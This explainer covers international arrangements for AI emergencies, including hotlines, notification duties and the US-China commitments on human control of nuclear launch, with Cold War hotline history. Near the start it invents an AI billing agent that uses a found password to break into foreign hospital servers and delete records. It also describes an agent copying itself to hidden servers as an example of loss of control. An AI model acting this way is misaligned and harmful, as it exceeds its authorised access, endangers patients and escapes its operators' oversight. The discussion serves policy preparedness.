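# Pre-agreed arrangements for international AI emergencies

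## What can be agreed before an AI emergency?

Pre-agreed arrangements for international AI emergencies are contacts, duties, thresholds and actions that governments or companies agree on in advance, in case an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across a border. States have had such arrangements for nuclear accidents and epidemics for decades. Those for AI are recent. Some are law, some are a line in a summit announcement, and many are only proposals. Nearly all are meant to save the time officials would otherwise spend finding out what has happened, working out whom to tell, reaching them and agreeing on a response.

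Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with its own access to software and networks. The agent's job is to clear duplicate billing records. It finds a working password in an old file, uses it to enter the servers of a hospital group in another country, and starts deleting what it classes as duplicates. By morning, three hospitals cannot open their patient files and are turning ambulances away. Nobody there knows that an AI agent is involved, or whether this is an accident or an attack.

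The case is invented but plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave much the same example in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*: an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026, AI agents did break into outside systems.

### Seven stages of delay

Seven things have to happen between the agent's first wrong step and the moment somebody stops the damage.

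| Letter | Stage | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Discovery | Hospital staff notice the missing files; engineers at the company notice what their agent did |
| *b* | The company's report | The company tells its own government |
| *c* | The decision to tell others | That government decides to warn the hospitals' government |
| *d* | Contact | An official reaches the right person on the other side |
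| *e* | Checking the claim | The hospitals' government compares the story with its own evidence |
| *f* | Joint decision | The two governments agree what to do |
| *g* | Action | The company cuts off the agent; the hospitals isolate and restore their servers |

The total delay is then

*T* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* + *f* + *g*

The sum is an upper limit, because stages can overlap. Hospital technicians can disconnect a server (part of *g*) while the company's lawyers are still drafting the report (*b*). Shortening one stage can also lengthen another. A government that passes on a half-understood report within the hour shortens *c* but probably lengthens *e* for the other side. And saving time in one stage can make little difference if another takes much longer. If the company takes three weeks to look at its logs, it hardly matters whether the two ministries then need ten seconds or two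 days to connect.

The people who first notice an AI emergency don't have the whole picture. Hospital staff, for example, see an outage. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an aid worker argues that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that AI's role might come out only later, if ever. The aid worker compares this to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals with no attacker involved.

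The company that developed the AI has the logs. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used ten documented incidents to test a set of rules for deciding which ones need an international response. It found that for most types of incident, the developer is almost the only one who can see the hazard at the start, and also has the least institutional incentive to report it. The people who could judge the harm cannot see what triggered it. The evidence is thin, since there were only ten cases and the people who wrote the rules judged them, but the incentive problem would be plausible without any study. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank RAND, found that detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited independent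 validation.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The domestic systems would need to come first because a government cannot share information about incidents it does not know about.

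Contact (*d*) is mostly routine between friendly states with working embassies, but not in the middle of the night or when the incident has knocked out the usual lines. Checking (*e*) is harder between rivals. An attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident, so the hospitals' government has good reason to doubt the message, even when it arrives quickly and is true.

On the joint decision, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI system that has slipped its operators' control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if such a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. An hour lost in *a* can therefore do more harm than an hour lost in *f*, because it may make *g* longer or impossible.

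### Incident, emergency, loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies whose definitions many governments borrow, lists the relevant harms in *Name it to tame it*: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. However, the OECD does not count near misses as incidents. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard", according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

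The broader usage is better for emergencies. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado give the example of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy. The developer who notices the theft is unlikely to see what the thieves do with the copy. A rule that requires confirmed harm will therefore tend to take effect too late for anyone to intervene.

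An AI emergency is an AI incident so severe or fast-moving that more than one state must act within minutes, days or weeks. The nearest official term is the OECD's "AI disaster", which techUK summarises as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Unlike a disaster, which is defined by how much damage there is, an emergency is defined by how soon several governments must act. The hospital case is an emergency from the first morning, even if the second country could cope alone once it knew what was happening. The theft of a model could be an emergency before anyone is harmed.

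Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. If the billing agent has copied itself to rented servers that nobody can find, the company has lost control of it. If an engineer can shut the agent down with one command as soon as she looks at her screen, the company has supervised it badly but still has control of it.

Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, applies the term to systems outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes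 it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. A duty to warn that applied only to strict loss of control would produce warnings when little could be done, while one that applied to every deviation would send officials so many reports that they would stop reading them.

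A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model loses this label when better ones appear, even though it can still do as much harm as before. An arrangement that covers only frontier models therefore needs someone to keep deciding which models qualify.

### Five kinds of arrangement

- An incident hotline is a standing line of communication with named contacts, reserved for warnings and questions about incidents. It shortens contact (*d*), and checking (*e*) if the people at each end can answer technical questions.
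- A notification duty is an obligation to tell a named authority or another state about an incident, usually within a deadline. It shortens *b* when a company owes it to a government, and *c* when one state owes it to another.
- An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, for instance to stop releasing a model if tests show that it can carry out serious cyberattacks. It aims at the decision (*f*), since the parties have done the arguing beforehand.
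- A response plan is a written sequence of actions, with responsible bodies, to follow after someone has confirmed an incident. It shortens *f* and *g*.
- A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that the parties declare must never occur. It should shorten *c* and *f*, because nobody has to debate whether a crossing is serious enough to mention.

None of the five arrangements directly addresses discovery. A reporting duty may lead a company to monitor its systems more closely, but it can also discourage monitoring, since a company that does not look has nothing to report. The arrangements also do little to help with checking, beyond what two technicians can settle over a hotline.

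If-then commitments are appealing because nobody has to predict when the condition will occur. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests behind such commitments to tripwires rather than forecasts. One limit it identifies is that the thresholds AI developers publish trigger measures only by the developers themselves. The billing company can promise to shut down its agent, but not that two health ministries will cooperate.

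Their other, more serious objection is to notification duties. A duty to report presumes a recipient who can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. In a pilot study, the same researchers rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that all but one would need advance preparation. They had planned to rate 65, gave each of the 13 at most two ratings, and call the numbers illustrative, so the count is weak evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If the message reaches a ministry where nobody has the authority to order a network offline, the fast warning has only moved the delay from *c* to *g*.

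### Why human control over weapons is different

States have also promised to keep humans in charge of decisions to use certain weapons. In Peru in November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this more broadly than what they affirmed, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

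Such a promise sets a minimum for *f* but does not speed up a warning. The accord protects the decision time in which an officer could notice that an alarm is false. A government that let software launch missiles without human approval would cut that time to almost nothing.

The two aims fit together better than they may seem to. Let *H* be the time from the start of an incident until the harm becomes irreversible. If the stages follow one another, the time left for deciding is

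*H* − (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e*) − *g*

Nobody can do much to change *H*, which may be only minutes in a nuclear alarm. Hotlines and reporting duties can shorten the earlier stages, and the time saved gives people longer to think, unless they have already handed the decision to a machine.

### How far an arrangement has got

Governments announce arrangements far more often than they use them, so it helps to separate five stages of adoption. An arrangement is *proposed* when someone has put it forward but no government has taken it up, and *endorsed* when governments have publicly agreed to it. It has been *given a procedure* when the parties have written down who contacts whom, about what and by when. It has been *exercised* when the people responsible have rehearsed that procedure, and *used* when they have relied on it in a real incident.

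An arrangement between two states has been exercised only if officials from both took part and somebody actually sent the warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Such sessions are useful practice for *f* and *g*, but only inside one government. The country assessment *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly treats exercises separately from arrangements. One criterion is whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network, and another is whether the country has joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024.

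History suggests that progress along this scale will be slow. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) concludes that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl accident prompted agreement on nuclear safety norms, the financial crash of 2007–08 produced new banking rules, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led states to strengthen their cyber authorities. If AI follows this pattern, serious arrangements will come after the first serious emergency. More modest ones could be made sooner, since technical experts can exchange contact details without a treaty. Chatham House notes that channels between such experts proved important during WannaCry and can work outside the constraints of national politics.

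### What holds the parties to it

Arrangements also differ in what happens when someone breaks them. Breaking a binding law, whether a treaty between states or a statute within one, has legal consequences. For example, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report certain incidents, and a company that fails to do so is breaking the law.

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation, so no court will enforce it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two examples, the American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. A government that breaks such a promise loses credibility and perhaps the other side's cooperation, which can be a significant loss between two nuclear powers.

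A voluntary company policy is even weaker, because the company can change it on its own. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues add that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of these practices legal requirements.

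An arrangement's legal force does not determine how far it has been adopted, so a treaty can go unused for decades while an informal list of phone numbers works on its first night. A binding rule may also cover only one step in the reporting chain. For example, a statute can require the billing company to report to its own government within days without requiring that government to inform the hospitals' government.

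## What did the United States and China agree about nuclear launch?

In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed to keeping nuclear launch under human control. The commitment is one sentence long and has no legal force, and it came with no definitions, no procedure and no way for either side to verify the other's compliance. Two years later, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions of any kind. There is much less evidence for that second understanding.

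### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, their meeting included the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line. The presidents told their officials to take the matter further.

The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Americans came away disappointed. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to American controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

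Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. The first is that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The second is that China cared more about using AI across its economy than about building human-level AI, so loss of control seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they claimed, noting that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Both men worked for Biden, and a Chinese participant might well describe the meeting differently.

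The Geneva talks probably made no progress on the nuclear question. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that they were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. Separate talks on nuclear arms had briefly resumed and then stalled. The sentence that came out of Lima therefore joined AI and nuclear arms, two subjects on which the governments had made little progress separately.

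China also seems to have changed its mind before the agreement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter told Sullivan that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text from a summit in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan wouldn't explain. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

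### One sentence, four versions

The American and Chinese governments each published an account of the Lima meeting, and both contain the words "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They are the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

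Two more Chinese texts followed within hours. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a short report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), and a spokesperson gave a longer account in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| Text | The nuclear decision | AI in the military |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | Weigh the risks carefully; develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
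| Chinese readout (stamped 08:28 the next day) | The presidents "stressed" the need for human control | Nothing |
| Xinhua (09:55) | They "stressed" the need for human control, "instead of AI" | Nothing |
| Chinese spokesperson (12:04) | The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control | Consider the risks seriously; take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The first Chinese readout left out the lines on military AI, but this probably doesn't reflect a disagreement, since the same ministry supplied them less than four hours later. The two governments' separate accounts use thirteen identical words on nuclear launch, which suggests that officials had settled the text before the presidents met. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely mirrored the one from Woodside a year earlier, and that the nuclear line was the notable addition.

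The sentence does not mention AI, although both governments included it in their remarks on AI. Taken literally, it also rules out an automatic system without AI that fires missiles when sensors detect explosions.

Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would say the two leaders had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House wrote only that they "affirmed the need" for it, which is less than a promise to maintain it.

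### Before and after the decision

A nuclear launch involves roughly five steps: sensors detect something; officers and software work out what it is; staff prepare options, including targets; a leader decides; and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision. Either country can use AI in the other four steps, including for early warning and targeting advice, without breaking its word.

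The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint pledge that year in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These pledges allow AI in the warning system but require people to stay involved in producing the warning. The Lima sentence has no such requirement, so only China made a new commitment there.

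### A false warning, minute by minute

The standard example of why this matters is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

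Suppose something similar happens today, with missiles that would take 30 minutes to arrive. The times below are invented, but their proportions are realistic enough to show the problem. The letters refer to the seven stages of delay. The example omits stages *b* and *c* because no company has to report anything.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect what looks like a launch (*a*) | 2 |
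| Officers compare it with radar and other evidence (*e*) | 6 |
| Staff reach the president and explain (*d*) | 4 |
| The president decides | 10 |
| Crews carry out the order before the missiles land (*g*) | 8 |

The Lima sentence protects the ten minutes in the fourth row, in the sense that a person has to be there and has to make the choice. It does not make them any longer. If the missiles came from a submarine near the coast and took 15 minutes, the time left for deciding would be

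15 − (2 + 6 + 4) − 8 = −5

If the number is negative, the president cannot decide before the missiles land unless somebody skips a step. The president could also accept the risk of waiting, which is safer if the alarm is false but terrible if it's true. Military planners dislike both options, so they have a strong reason to use AI to speed up the checking.

If they succeed and software cuts the six minutes of checking to one, the president would have 15 minutes instead of ten in the 30-minute case. The extra time could strengthen human control, but it would come from the minutes when someone like Petrov could look at the radar, think about it and say that the warning made no sense.

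The software's reliability can also mislead people who don't think about base rates. Imagine a system that never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An official could truthfully tell the president that it is 99.99% reliable. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

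So 99 alarms in 100 would be false. Now put the same system in the middle of a crisis over Taiwan, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%

The same alarm from the same software is almost certainly false in the first case and probably real in the second. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about politics, which a human has to supply. A false alarm is most dangerous in the crisis, because the president would have good reason to believe the alarm and would still be wrong roughly one time in eleven.

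Designers could unintentionally make this worse. If the software merges satellite and radar data into a single score, the officer may never see that the radar is blank. If it also ranks the options for a response, the president may pick from a list that already assumes an attack. A human makes the decision in all of these cases, so a president could comply fully with the Lima sentence and still start a nuclear war because of a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

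Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he has a related worry about conventional warfare. He said the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

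### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI.

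These are three different rules. The first would apply to every decision, down to a drone's choice of target, and the second only to major actions. The third would let a general approve the start of an operation and leave the rest to software. Trump's own account doesn't help to choose between them. He told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least some minimal limits on AI, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

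The bigger problem is that the understanding rests on Bessent's word. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents this line as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, not as something they had agreed.

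Xi had already used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to be "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). So the Shenzhen wording looks like his usual line on AI. Trump and Xi may have discussed weapons in private, with Xinhua summarising the discussion in general terms, or Bessent may have read a military promise into a stock phrase.

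If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers more than Lima but sets a lower standard. Lima calls for human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*, which would include a soldier who presses a button when the screen turns red.

Trump and Xi had an opportunity to put something in writing the same day, when they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. Global Times published the text in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The fourth and last point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that all three governments published nearly identical versions. The omission is weak evidence against Bessent's account,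 since Putin would also have had to accept any line on AI, but the declaration shows that the three governments could agree on a text when they wanted one.

### Russia and the United Nations

Russia matters because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked Russia and China to match the American, British and French pledge on human control. China partly met that request in Lima.

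Russia's joint statements with the other nuclear powers are less specific. In January 2022 it joined China, the United States, France and Britain in a statement on preventing nuclear war, which TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны* gives in full. Each said it would maintain and strengthen its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch by faulty software would presumably count as unintended, but the five governments did not mention AI or say that a human must make the launch decision.

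States without nuclear weapons have tried to set a rule through the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a yes vote would have placed little legal obligation on either government. The United States voted no even though its own policy already called for a human in the loop. Nuclear powers seem more willing to make this promise in their own statements than to accept wording from other states.

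### Is a cheap promise worth anything?

*China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the Lima statement a big victory for Biden. A sceptic would say that Biden and Xi had promised not to do something neither wanted to do, since leaders don't usually want to hand their most important power to a machine. Sullivan conceded to the White House press corps that he did not think there was an imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

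Neither side could tell whether the other was cheating, either. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, let inspectors look at missiles and count warheads, but human control can't be checked that way. Engineers could change the launch software after an inspector had seen it. Even a perfect view of the code wouldn't reveal whether the officer using it feels free to disagree with it. Verification talks don't look likely soon. A Chinese scholar told Global Times (2026) that three-way nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

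Sullivan defends the Lima agreement as a first step. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two countries could agree on something about AI. Events since then give this reasonable hope only modest support. When a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, he said, "No, obviously not." He urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but by his account they showed little interest. Officials only began exploring new talks in the spring of 2026, and they told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had prompted them. Those efforts led to the September agreement to set up an incident channel. Lima may have made that agreement easier to reach, but the alarm over Mythos explains its timing much better.

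A better argument for the promise is that it could later rule out something a country wants to do. Asia Financial reports that China had about 500 operational warheads according to a 2023 Pentagon estimate, and that the Pentagon expected more than 1,000 by 2030, with much of the force at higher readiness. China also has an official policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to absorb an attack before responding, and whose missiles aren't ready to fly within minutes, has little use for automatic launch. As more of China's missiles become ready to fly quickly, automatic launch will become more tempting. A general who then proposes removing humans from the launch decision will have to explain why China should break a commitment that Xi made personally. An American general would also have to justify breaking the American commitment, although the president who made it has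 left office.

That benefit depends on officials inside each government taking the sentence seriously, and competition between the countries discourages this. At his press conference after Shenzhen, Trump said the United States and China could work together on safeguards and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", Global Times reported.

On the scale of adoption, the Lima statement has only reached *endorsed*. The two governments have not given it a procedure, and they have not announced a definition of human control, a list of the systems it covers or a person to call with questions. "Exercised" and "used" fit the statement less well than they fit a hotline, because a government keeps this promise by not doing something. But officials could rehearse their response to a false warning together, or explain to each other how many people have to confirm an alarm before it reaches the president.

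The Shenzhen understanding is between *proposed* and *endorsed*, because it rests on one government's account of a shared commitment and there is no shared text. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). That plan may be the next chance to put the understanding in writing.

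## Have crisis hotlines worked in the past?

A hotline would give each government someone to call, which the Lima statement did not. US officials announced plans for an AI hotline just before the September 2026 summit, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The obvious precedent is the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Both sides answered it during crises, though Moscow also used it to make a threat. The lines between Washington and Beijing have worked much less well because Chinese officials have tended not to answer. The channel with the best record is a US–Russian one that carries routine notices of missile launches and kept working during the war in Ukraine.

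### Eleven and a half hours in 1962

On 26 October 1962, while American warships patrolled the approaches to Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy proposing that Soviet ships carry no more weapons to the island and that the United States promise not to invade it. The Soviet military specialists there would then have no reason to stay. A messenger delivered the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the embassy's note in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), also records that officials passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took 11 hours and 32 minutes to get from the embassy to the White House.

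The embassy's English version is marked 7 p.m., a little over two hours after the messenger arrived. Coding, sending, decoding and delivery probably took most of the other nine hours. This was not slow for the time. A diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours to reach the White House, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*.

Leaders could get round the delay by broadcasting their messages, but their generals and allies would then also hear any concessions they made. On 28 October Kennedy replied to a message that Khrushchev had broadcast, explaining that the official text had not yet reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

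While Khrushchev's letter of the 26th was still on its way, the head of the KGB's Washington station unofficially suggested a similar deal over lunch with John Scali, a television reporter. Kennedy's advisers thought the two offers were coordinated. In fact, the KGB man was acting on his own initiative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The mistake did no harm because the offers happened to match.

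### The teletype line

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed it to American officials. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made the need for it clear, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963.

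The hotline between Washington and Moscow, shown in films as a red telephone, was a pair of teletype machines, which print at one end what an operator types at the other. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and a radio circuit was the backup. Simon and Simon explain that the negotiators chose text over speech because a telephone call makes hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslation more likely. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated.

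The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which FAS has published, required each government to keep the line working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. It did not require either government to send a warning or answer one. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States thought the two sides should generally reserve the line for emergencies.

The hotline's first real test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A message from the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers, received a translation and replied at 8:57, according to the Johnson library's page for *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). The exchange took about an hour, whereas a letter in 1962 had taken more than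 eleven hours just to arrive.

By 10 June the line had carried 20 messages. The most useful ones concerned the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. An official told senators the next day that Washington had at first thought the attackers were probably Egyptian (*Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Jewish Virtual Library). Washington used the line to warn Moscow, then to correct itself once Israel admitted responsibility. Simon and Simon found that Kosygin first heard of the attack this way. He passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. Of the seven stages of delay, the line shortened contact (*d*) and probably checking (*e*), since the Soviets got the explanation along with the news.

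Other messages were less helpful. The opening Soviet message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been in the war for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted it before the war began, perhaps to buy time for the Arab armies, though they admit that Moscow may not have known about the other fighting. On 10 June Kosygin used the line to issue an ultimatum that the Soviet Union would take steps "including military" ones if Israel did not stop. Johnson made no counter-threat. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and asked him to contact Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. Kosygin did so. The line also helped the two men defuse the threat in a little over three hours.

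Simon and Simon's main criticism is that the rest of the government could not keep up with the hotline. On 6 June about ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission, and a faster line would not have shortened that delay. On 10 June a KGB officer had instructions to find out informally how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened, but his lunch with an American official took place too late to affect the leaders' exchange. A fast line can therefore push people into answering before they have heard from their own sources.

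### How much credit does the line deserve?

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) say the two powers used it dozens of times, but they may be counting messages rather than crises. None of these episodes ended in a war between the two powers.

That sounds like a strong record, but it would be likely even if the line were useless. Suppose that each crisis carries a 2% risk of war without a hotline, and that a hotline halves this to 1%. These percentages are invented. The chance of getting through 11 crises without a war is

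0.98¹¹ ≈ 80% without the hotline

0.99¹¹ ≈ 90% with it

A hotline that halved the risk of war would be very valuable, but the absence of war barely helps to distinguish it from one that did nothing. Similarly, the United States and China have avoided war through several crises in which nobody answered the hotline, but this doesn't prove that answering is unnecessary.

The messages sent over the hotline are better evidence, although researchers can readily read only those from 1967. They show that the hotline clearly helped on 8 and 10 June. Simon and Simon conclude that Kosygin's message of 5 June could have gone through ordinary diplomatic channels and arrived a few hours later without harm. Neither side had used the hotline in the three weeks before the Six-Day War, when it might have done the most good.

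### Why routine messages help

The 1963 agreement left leaders to decide what was worth saying. In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the United States and the Soviet Union listed some events in advance. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The same duty applied if their warning systems picked up unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems. They also had to announce planned missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. The hotline was to be the main channel for anything urgent. (A convention on warning other states about nuclear accidents followed only in 1986.)

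This agreement shortened the time needed to decide to tell the other side (*c*). The alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 looks like the kind of event it was meant to cover. But the agreement did not set a format for the messages, so an official who saw an unexplained object on radar still had to work out what to write.

The two governments filled much of this gap in 1987, when they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Under the agreement, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 March 1988*, the centres would send launch notices by a dedicated fax link, with a scope and format that both sides were to agree on. Staff would meet at least once a year to sort out problems, and either side could send extra messages as a sign of goodwill. The two sides could agree on what to put in a launch notice even though they had rather different worries. According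 to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the Americans feared that one side would misread the other or that a third party would drag them into a war, while the Soviets mainly feared a direct attack by a stronger United States.

The agreement let each government staff its centre as it liked. The American centre works in three eight-hour shifts, with written procedures for each kind of notice and a Russian speaker always on duty, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. By 2012 it was exchanging information with more than 55 governments (U.S. State Department, 2012, *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*). It has since also taken on cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*).

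Routine traffic helps because it exposes faults before an emergency does. Take a simple case with invented numbers. The named contact at the other end changes jobs every two years on average, and nobody passes on the new name. If the two offices exchange messages daily, someone notices the next morning. If the line is silent for four years, as the Moscow–Washington hotline was after the 1967 war, the chance that the old contact is still there is

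e^(−4/2) ≈ 14%

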